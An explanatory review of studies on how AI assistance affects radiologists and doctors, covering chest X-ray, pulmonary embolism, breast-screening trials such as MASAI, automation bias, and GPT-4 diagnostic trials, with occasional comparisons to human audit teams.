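AI did not improve radiologists' performance on average in the chest X-ray experiment, but it helped some and hurt others. A hospital that could tell them apart could give AI only to those it helped. In an analysis published in March 2024, Yu and colleagues used data from the same experiment to look for ways to predict who would benefit. Experience, specialisation, familiarity with AI and accuracy without AI did not reliably predict who gained. The AI's error on a case was a much better predictor, but nobody knows that error when deciding whether to use AI.

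### How much the effect varied

Yu and colleagues analysed the readings of 140 radiologists, who judged cases from a pool of 324. For each case, the radiologists gave the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 pathologies (diseases and other findings, such as a broken rib). The absolute error is the difference between a radiologist's probability and the specialist panel's average. The treatment effect is the error without AI minus the error with it, so a positive number means that AI helped. If the panel's average is 70 and a radiologist answers 50 without AI and 60 with it, the error falls from 20 to 10 and the effect is +10. Most of the radiologists never read the same case both with and without AI, so their effect is the average error on 30 cases without AI minus the average error on 30 other cases with it.

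The average effect was +0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The table shows how far individual radiologists differed.

| | Range of errors without AI | Range of treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 pathologies | 6.083 to 14.175 | −1.295 to 1.440 |
| "Abnormal" | 12.705 to 48.486 | −8.914 to 5.563 |

Across all pathologies, the middle half of the radiologists spanned a range of 2.0 points in unassisted error and 0.8 points in the effect of AI assistance. AI could therefore move a radiologist ahead of some colleagues, but it couldn't turn a weak reader into a strong one. The effects look small partly because the panel found ten of the 15 pathologies in fewer than 5% of patients, and most radiologists give these a low probability with or without AI.

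"Abnormal" means that the X-ray shows a problem of any kind, so it is the closest of the 15 to an auditor's question. The AI also did worst on it. The AI's probability differed from the panel's by more than 40 points in 62% of these readings, compared with 7% across all pathologies. Some of the wide spread may therefore come from radiologists reacting differently to poor predictions.

Chance alone would make some radiologists look helped and others hurt. Yu and colleagues adjusted for this using empirical Bayes, which estimates how much of the variation is due to chance and pulls each radiologist's result towards the average accordingly. The table shows the ranges after this adjustment. Yu and colleagues also split the radiologists at the median treatment effect and found a highly significant gap between the two halves (+0.47 versus −0.36). That test adds little, because sorting people by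 a number and then comparing the halves on the same number will nearly always produce a significant gap.

Whether AI hurt a radiologist also depends on the measure. Averaged across pathologies, AI raised every radiologist's estimated sensitivity, by between 1.9 and 11.8 percentage points. Its estimated effect on specificity ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.1. A radiologist whose probabilities moved away from the panel's may still have caught more disease, and an audit team that worries mainly about missed problems would count that as help.

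### Experience and skill were poor guides

Yu and colleagues had survey data on three characteristics for 136 of the radiologists. They also combined all three in a model that predicted who would gain more from AI.

| Group | Effect | Comparison group | Effect | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 years' experience | +0.20 | More than 6 years | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Chest specialists | +0.12 | Other radiologists | +0.07 | 0.81 |
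| Experience with AI tools | +0.14 | No experience with AI tools | −0.06 | 0.47 |
| Predicted to gain more | +0.07 | Predicted to gain less | +0.09 | 0.92 |

None of the differences is significant, and the combined model did no better than guessing, but a modest link is still possible. A perfect predictor would have separated the two halves by 0.83 points. For years of experience, the p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.25 to 0.67 for the gap between the halves, so experience could still explain part, but not all, of the variation.

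Regression to the mean is the only reason a simple analysis of the experiment appears to confirm that radiologists' accuracy without AI predicts how much AI helps them. Accuracy seems a more promising predictor because weak readers have the most room to improve. But an unusually good or bad result is partly luck, and luck doesn't usually repeat, so the next result tends to be closer to average.

Suppose two radiologists each have a true average error of 10 points, with or without AI. Radiologist A has bad luck on the first batch of cases, and radiologist B has good luck.

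| | First batch, no AI | Second batch, no AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Radiologist B | 7 | 10 | 10 |

Someone who uses the first batch to measure both skill and the effect of AI will conclude that AI helped the weaker reader by 3 points and hurt the stronger one by 3. Split sampling avoids this error by using the first batch to rank the radiologists and the second as the baseline for the effect of AI. The measured effect is then zero for both. In practice, luck would affect the second batch too, but independently of the first.

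Yu and colleagues ran the analysis with and without split sampling. Without it, each extra point of unassisted error was associated with 0.36 points more improvement from AI, a highly significant result. With it, the figure fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.25. For shoulder fractures, the analysis without split sampling gave an implausible 5.6 points of extra improvement for each extra point of error. The same flaw could affect any study that reports that the weakest participants benefited most, if it measured their unassisted performance and their benefit on the same cases.

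Skill may still predict how much radiologists benefit from AI on some individual pathologies. Yu and colleagues report no significant link for any of the 15 they tested, after correcting for multiple tests. But their supplementary tables give p-values of 0.003 for lesions and 0.005 for "abnormal", and both would remain significant under the standard form of the correction they used (Benjamini–Hochberg). On "abnormal", a radiologist with 10 more points of unassisted error gained about 1.8 points more from AI.

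Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally also more accurate with it, so a department that wants the most accurate AI-assisted readers should probably start with those who are most accurate on their own.

### The AI's error mattered more than the reader

Yu and colleagues also sorted the readings by how far the AI's probability was from the panel's.

| Distance between AI and panel | Share of readings | Treatment effect |
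|---|---|---|
| 0–20 points | 81.9% | +0.7 |
| 20–40 points | 11.1% | −1.5 |
| 40–60 points | 5.0% | −3.6 |
| 60–80 points | 1.9% | −6.6 |
| 80–100 points | 0.2% | −16.8 |

Small gains on four-fifths of the readings and larger losses on the rest almost exactly cancel.

The direction of the error mattered as well. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too low improved the radiologists' answers by 2.7 points, while predictions that were too high by the same amount worsened them by 2.9. Even predictions that were 40 to 60 points too low helped. This may follow from the earlier finding that AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' own probabilities. Raising an answer reduces its error if the panel's figure is higher still, but increases it if the panel's figure is low. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mechanism from these patterns, because the cases on which the AI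 errs may differ from other cases in many ways.

This result is mainly a reason to build a more accurate AI, or to find warning signs that a prediction is poor. The AI's error can't determine who gets help, because calculating it requires the right answer. The result also doesn't mean developers should make AI report low probabilities, because absolute error treats a missed disease and a false alarm of the same size as equally bad, which few hospitals or audit teams would accept.

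### The same advice in a different form

Cases that are hard for an AI may also be hard for people, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of a wrong prediction. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which cases came with wrong advice. In 2022, they gave 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each. Of these 220 doctors, 180 were still in training. The advice supposedly came from an AI called ChestAId, but radiologists had prepared it. Each doctor received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

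Some doctors saw a box around the part of the image that supported the diagnosis (what the researchers call a local explanation). The others saw, for comparison, a typical X-ray of the suggested condition (a global explanation).

| | Box on the image | Typical X-ray for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Accuracy was about 60 to 70 points lower when the advice was wrong. The same X-rays appeared with both correct and wrong advice, so harder cases can't explain the gap. Because no doctor recorded an answer without AI, the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from correct advice helping and how much from wrong advice hurting, or which doctors would have done better alone.

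Doctors answered more accurately with boxes than with comparison images when the advice was correct. The difference with wrong advice could easily be due to chance. Doctors also followed advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether it was right or wrong, so a format that reduces under-reliance may also increase over-reliance.

Non-specialists did better with boxes when the AI's correct advice came with a high confidence figure, and radiologists did better with them when the figure was low. Changing the display could therefore change how specialists compare with non-specialists. The confidence figure was a random number between 65% and 94%, unrelated to whether the advice was right, so these doctors were reacting to a number they should have ignored. Radiologists did rate wrong advice as much less useful than correct advice, while non-specialists rated the two more similarly. That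 suggests expertise helps people notice bad advice, though they may still follow it.

Language models have since made many more kinds of explanation possible. Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) compared several in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. Radiologists performed best when the model showed step-by-step reasoning, which also helped them rely on it more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though this format is familiar in medicine.

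### What hospital records can and cannot show

The field study of pulmonary embolism by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed radiologists through years of ordinary work, rather than the few sittings of an experiment. It covers 117,063 scans, of which 53,880 have a prediction from a commercial image classifier that the hospital system introduced between 2019 and 2022. The average radiologist agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% when it flagged one.

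Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's all-clears more readily than its warnings. The counts make this doubtful. Only the AI found a clot in 1.7% of scans, and only the radiologist found one in 1.6%, so the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common. Radiologists disagreed with a much larger percentage of warnings than of all-clears because the AI gave far fewer warnings, flagging only 11% of scans.

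Radiologists rejected far fewer flags after the first year, but they continued to differ from one another. A radiologist at the 95th percentile for rejections rejected about 65% of flags at first, 30% by the second year and 50% by the fifth. The median rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. Years of experience again had no clear relationship with agreement with the AI. Women accepted 88% of flags and men 82%, but with so many comparisons, one difference of that size could be due to chance.

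Chance probably accounts for much of the spread, because these rates have no correction like the one Yu and colleagues used. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read 300 between them, or about seven each. At a flag rate of 11%, they averaged less than one flagged scan each, and a radiologist with a single flagged scan can only have a rejection rate of 0% or 100%. The next 41 radiologists had about four flagged scans each.

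A more basic problem is that the records include no independent check of who was right, so a radiologist who rejects half the flags could be the most careless in the department or the most accurate. Agreement with a flag doesn't prove that the AI influenced the radiologist either, because the typical radiologist had already opened 99.7% of cases before the alert arrived and might have found the same clots unaided.

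Follow-up scans don't show whether radiologists were right to diagnose clots that the AI had not flagged. When a patient with such a diagnosis had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of cases. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan that soon, and they were presumably not typical.

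Other studies did check whether the readings were correct. AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* (2023) describes research in which AI shortened patients' waits for a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism but did not make radiologists more accurate. In more recent research reported by DOTmed, reviewers examined scans on which the radiologist and the AI disagreed. They sided with the radiologist in 85.6% of cases where only the AI had flagged a clot, and in 89.8% of cases where only the radiologist had found one. If that were also true in the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, most of the early rejections would have been correct, and the later fall in rejections might mean that radiologists were starting to rely on the AI too much. But the AI may also have improved, or the hospitals may differ from those in the research DOTmed reports.

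### Choosing who should get assistance

These results don't support simple policies such as reserving AI for junior or weaker radiologists. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with and without AI on a representative set of cases before deciding who should use it. They don't say how many cases this would take, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

The correction for measurement error implies that chance accounted for about 14% of the variance in radiologists' average unassisted errors. Given the spread of those averages, the standard deviation of one radiologist's error from case to case must be roughly 3.5 points. If the radiologist reads *n* cases with AI and *n* different cases without it, the standard error of the estimated effect of AI on that radiologist is about 3.5 × √(2/*n*). Most participants read 30 cases per condition, which gives a standard error of 0.9 points,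 about the size of the effects themselves.

A hospital would need about 190 cases read with AI and 190 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 1 point at the usual 5% significance level. AI had an effect that large only on the radiologists it affected most. Detecting an effect of half a point would require about 770 cases each way. Having the radiologist read the same cases with and without AI would reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty would cancel out, but the radiologist would need time to forget the first reading.

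An audit team would find this even harder, since the cases that matter most are rare. Suppose AI raises an auditor's sensitivity from 70% to 80%. Detecting that change with the same reliability would take about 290 problem transcripts with AI and another 290 without it. If 2% of transcripts contain a problem, the auditor would have to read about 14,500 transcripts in each condition. A test set with a high share of known problems would be much smaller, although auditors may behave differently when problems are common.

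Few teams could do this for every auditor, let alone repeat it for every new version of the AI. Individual testing is practical for catching large harms, such as an auditor who accepts nearly everything the AI says. For smaller effects, it makes more sense to pool the auditors' results to find which types of case AI helps with. Agarwal and colleagues likewise assigned cases by the AI's prediction rather than by who the radiologist was.

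## AI in breast screening, from sorting cases to misleading readers

Agarwal and colleagues only calculated what would happen if a hospital divided chest X-rays between radiologists and AI, but breast-screening programmes have tried something similar with real patients. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI determined whether each examination needed one or two radiologists, and the radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. But in a laboratory study, experienced readers using AI missed cancers that they had found without it. These results can both be right because the trial measured the effect over all cases, while the laboratory study looked at cases the AI got wrong and made them far more common than they are in screening.

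### Sorting examinations in the MASAI trial

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each examination, which is called double reading. They typically work independently. If either sees something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Nearly all of this work goes into examinations of women who don't have breast cancer, and breast radiologists are in short supply.

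*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to double reading without AI or to AI-supported screening. The AI was Transpara 1.7.0, from ScreenPoint Medical (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

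Double reading 1,000 examinations takes 2,000 readings. If one radiologist reads 900 of the examinations and two radiologists read the other 100, the total is 900 + 200 = 1,100 readings, or 45% fewer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a 44.3% reduction in the trial, which implies about 1,114 readings per 1,000 examinations, so roughly one examination in nine had a second reader. This kind of sorting can save at most 50% of readings, because a radiologist still reads every examination.

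To find out how many cancers each method missed, the researchers counted interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
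| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, which is the 29% rise in detection that the trial had reported earlier. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

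### How firm the gains are

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it mainly aimed to show that the new method is not much worse than the old one, which is sensible for a method that saves so much work. The researchers compared the AI group's interval-cancer rate with the other group's and set a margin of 20%, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates had to lie below 1.2. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

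The trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because its confidence interval extends above 1. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The two groups differed by 11 interval cancers, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 with counts of this size. ecancer nevertheless reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the difference nonsignificant. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but that difference could be due to chance too.

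The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is hard to interpret. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, while 11 fewer came to light afterwards, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Sensitivity would have risen to 78.4% even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from fewer cancers appearing later.

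Some of the additional cancers may be dangerous ones that screening caught early, while others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. The position paper favours the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help settle this, since cancers that radiologists found early can't turn up in the next round. Safety audits have a similar problem, because an AI that finds many trivial faults will raise the team's measured sensitivity even if the team misses as many serious faults as before.

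The trial also can't show whether the gain came from the sorting or from the marks on the images, because the AI group had both. The marks are the more obvious explanation, since sorting alone only removes readers, which doesn't find cancers. But older computer-aided detection software also marked suspicious areas. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes how American hospitals adopted it after regulators approved it in 1998, at a cost of over $400 million a year, and how a later study found no significant improvement in screening. Transpara may simply be much more accurate than that software.

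Sorting could also help indirectly, by changing how radiologists read. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, according to Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Suppose seven of 1,000 women have cancer, and six of the seven are among the 100 with the highest scores. Then 6% of those 100 women would have cancer, compared with 0.7% of all 1,000, and a radiologist reading their examinations might search more carefully. A trial with separate groups for sorting and marking could distinguish these explanations.

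The trial also took place in only one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, which limits how widely its results apply. AJMC reports that 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, so a department with junior readers might get different results.

### A safety net in German screening

Germany's screening programme used AI differently, and its results give some idea of how much alerts contribute. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination. The AI, Vara MG, tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal" before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net": if a radiologist judged an examination clear that the AI had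 rated among the most suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

| | AI tagged as normal | Safety-net alert shown |
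|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 2,233 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |
| Recalls per cancer | 95 | 2.7 |

The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the alerts could account for most of the gain. The second radiologist might have flagged some of these cancers without an alert, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far in saying that radiologists would otherwise have missed them. Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, and it will take years of follow-up to learn how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

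The comparison is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, instead of examinations being assigned at random. Some radiologists used it to read examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software could enlarge all four images at once. The examinations read without AI therefore included more cancers to begin with. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to adjust for the AI's prediction and for which radiologists had read the examination. Before the adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4 without it. AI use was associated with higher detection both before and after the adjustment, but with no increase in recalls only after it.

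The additional cancers also differ from those in MASAI. In the German programme, detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that often never becomes invasive, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. In MASAI, sensitivity improved for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ. Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious concern in the German data.

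### When the AI is wrong

A trial can show that AI helps on average even when some women are worse off because the AI misled their radiologist. To measure that harm, researchers need many cases where the AI is wrong. These are rare in ordinary screening, so researchers plant errors or collect real ones.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram is, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

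| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists, who had read mammograms for five months on average, were also the most likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. As in the ChestAId experiment, nobody read the images without AI help for comparison.

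Later studies have included unaided readings and used real AI systems. In 2024 and 2025, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (*Automation bias in action*, 2026) tested ten readers from Britain's national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers used a commercial AI system from Lunit and deliberately included many of its real mistakes. Of the 60 cases, 14 were cancers that the AI had missed and 14 were false alarms. The readers judged all 60 without AI and, six weeks later, judged them again with it.

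On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone but only five or six with AI. On the AI's false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes the case of a healthy woman in which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI. Only two did so with AI, although the software had marked three areas.

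It seems odd that false alarms should make readers more accurate. Readers may have become less willing to recall anyone when they had AI, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. They may have taken the absence of a mark, or a low score beside one, as a sign that all was well. Eye tracking partly fits this explanation, since on the missed cancers the readers' eyes paused 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. The AI reading always came second, so some of the change could also reflect a hastier second look. But *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) points out that the readers' eye movements didn't change on cases where the AI's marks were correct, and general haste should have affected those too.

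Experience seems to protect readers better against false alarms than against misses. An experienced reader can examine a marked area and decide that it is harmless, but has nothing to check when the AI fails to mark a cancer. Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on reducing misses without showing readers more marks. These goals conflict, because the simplest way to reduce misses is to lower the threshold for marking an area, which adds marks. Cases with more marks also took longer to read, with a median of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with at least four.

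In a third study, led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports that the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category without telling the radiologists. When they saw the wrong advice before making their own assessment, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of cases and the two most experienced in 30.0%. These figures are very rough because each group was so small. They are compatible with the chest X-ray finding that experience didn't predict who benefits overall, because experienced radiologists may resist wrong advice better but also have less to gain from correct advice.

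The radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But they always saw the heatmaps in their last round, so practice may have contributed.

### Why both results can hold

The largest difference between MASAI and the laboratory studies is how often the AI was wrong. In Taib and colleagues' study, AI lowered readers' sensitivity by 32 percentage points on the cancers it failed to mark. If AI has that effect and also raises sensitivity on the cancers it does mark, the share of cancers it fails to mark determines whether readers find more overall.

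| Share of cancers the AI fails to mark | Loss in overall sensitivity | Gain needed on the other cancers to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 6.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 35% (Taib and colleagues' test) | 11.2 points | 17.2 points |

In screening, the relevant share is probably near the top of the table. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Transpara correctly classifies most of the cancers that radiologists find at screening and about half of the interval cancers. AI can't cause readers to miss an interval cancer they would have missed anyway, so the possible losses come mainly from the few screen-detected cancers the AI misclassifies.

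The 32-point loss may change when errors are rarer. Readers who saw a wrong suggestion in almost half the cases had good reason to be suspicious. Radiologists whose AI has been right for months may check it less, so each error could do more harm. In an editorial on the study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that experienced radiologists used to a good system may overlook a drop in its performance after a software update. Laboratory studies therefore exaggerate how often AI misleads readers, but they could exaggerate or understate the harm when it does.

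AI can help readers even in an artificial test. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), half of the 150 mammograms showed cancer, far more than in screening, but the cases weren't chosen to include many AI errors. Readers were more accurate with AI than without it, which is augmentation. But the AI alone did better still, as Wolfe notes in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, so there was no complementarity.

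How the AI can affect a reader's judgement also matters. The German safety net appeared only after a radiologist had found nothing, so it could cause a false alarm but couldn't lead anyone to dismiss a suspicion, as the "normal" tags could. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The shorter reading saves time but is risky if the tag is wrong.

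Pesapane recommends in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that radiologists make their own assessment before looking at the AI's. His experiment gives this only weak support. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it before doing their own reading, and in 61 of 180 when they saw it afterwards. The safety net may work well more because it alerts radiologists only when it has found something than because it comes after their reading.

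The laboratory readers also had a different task from those in MASAI. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists chose a category on the same scale as the suggestion, so they could copy it. The radiologists in MASAI decided whether to recall a woman, and two of them read each of the riskiest examinations.

But the laboratory results help identify a weak point in MASAI's sorting. If the AI gives a low score to a woman who has cancer, it is also less likely to mark the cancer, and only one radiologist will read her examination, in the situation where that radiologist is most likely to be falsely reassured. The trial shows that such cases did not outweigh the gains, but it doesn't show how many there were. An audit team that used AI scores to decide which transcripts get a second reader would have the same problem. It could estimate the size of the problem by giving a random sample of low-scoring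 transcripts to two people who can't see the scores.

### A learned rule for choosing between AI and clinician

MASAI used a fixed cut-off to decide how many radiologists should read an examination. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes an earlier system, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which learns from past cases whether to accept the AI's answer or leave the decision to a clinician. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis, but not the image. It then estimates whether the AI or the clinician was more often right at each level of the score.

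CoDoC uses the AI's confidence to decide which cases go to a clinician, with thresholds fitted to a particular AI and a particular group of clinicians. Suppose that, among past cases the AI scored near 0.5, the clinicians were right 90% of the time and the AI 60%. CoDoC would send new cases with that score to a clinician. It would accept the AI's answer at scores near 0 or 1, where the AI is usually more accurate. On a set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual double reading without missing more cancers, and clinicians would have needed to read only a third of the cases.

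As with the policy for chest X-rays, these results come entirely from historical data, and clinicians might behave differently once a hospital used the rule. Dvijotham and Cemgil say CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred cases to learn from. But 300 ordinary screening examinations would include about two cancers, far too few to learn where the AI misses them, so a hospital would have to add many known cancers to the sample.

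Eisemann and colleagues made a similar calculation with their more recent German data. If nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists would have done 57% fewer readings and recalled 15% fewer women, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among those examinations. Without human readings of these cases, a hospital would also find it harder to notice if the AI started to miss more cancers, which would make regular testing even more necessary. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

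## Doctors advised or checked by AI, and their skill without it

Mammography AI scores every image, whether or not a radiologist asks for help, whereas doctors usually consult language models by typing a question. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of how often these models give harmful medical advice, reports that 66% of American physicians use them. In an early trial, doctors with GPT-4 did little better than doctors without it, and GPT-4 alone did better than either group. Doctors gained more in a later trial that organised how they consulted the model. In Kenyan clinics, a model that checked visits in the background reduced errors, mostly after managers had persuaded clinicians to act on its alerts. The evidence is mixed on whether using AI weakens doctors' own skill. After their clinics introduced AI, Polish doctors found fewer growths when working without it than they had before, but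 a Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill.

The arrangements in these studies differ in ways that also matter for an audit team.

| | Advice on request | Checking in the background | Marking during the examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges first | Usually the doctor | The clinician | Doctor and AI together |
| What triggers the AI | The doctor's question | The clinician completing part of the record | Nothing, it is always on |
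| What the person still practises | Asking good questions and weighing the answers | The whole consultation | Judging what the AI marks, with less unaided searching |

### Doctors who could ask GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work with or without GPT-4 in late 2023. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google. They had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Nobody had published these cases, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The graders didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4.

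The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. The doctors received no such help with their prompts.

GPT-4's 92% score probably overstates how much better it was than the doctors at diagnosis. Only 2 of the 19 points were for the final diagnosis. Most of the rest were for plausible alternatives and lists of findings, and a blank earned nothing. A model can fill in every box in seconds, while the doctors had about ten minutes per case. The score also comes from only 18 answers, three for each case. On the final diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0, so the trial can't rule out a large benefit on the part that matters most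 to patients.

*Augmentation or erosion?* lists explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed but did not test for why the doctors got so little from a model that scored so well. The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

GPT-4 was more helpful with decisions about what to do next for a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors that ended in April 2024, doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher than those who didn't. But *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that the doctors using GPT-4 also took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

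### Changing how doctors consult the model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused Goh and colleagues' cases and scoring with 70 doctors, but made consulting the AI much easier. The doctors were shown how to paste a case into a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then pasted in the case with their answers. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, then compare its view with the doctor's and comment on where they disagreed.

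| | Goh and colleagues (medians) | Everett and colleagues (averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if it went second |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% or 90% |

The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results. With either figure, the gap between the AI and the assisted doctors shrank from 16 points to between 2 and 8.

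This makes poor prompting a more plausible explanation for the first result, but several other things also changed. The AI offered more diagnoses than the doctors needed, and it commented on their answers. More of the doctors were also used to such tools. In the first trial, 16% used language models at least weekly, while 33% and 42% of the doctors in the two later groups called themselves frequent users of generative AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who consulted the AI second, so part of their improvement may come from looking at the case a second time.

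Whether doctors consulted the AI before or after answering made no significant difference to their total score. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% higher. Those who answered first improved this part of their answer in 52 cases, made it worse in 12 and left its score unchanged in 83. Committing to an answer may have made them less willing to change it, as may also have happened with the radiologists who judged knee scans. However, when an AI scores nearly 90%, doctors will tend to do better with whichever order makes them defer to it more. If the AI were often wrong, answering first could be the better choice.

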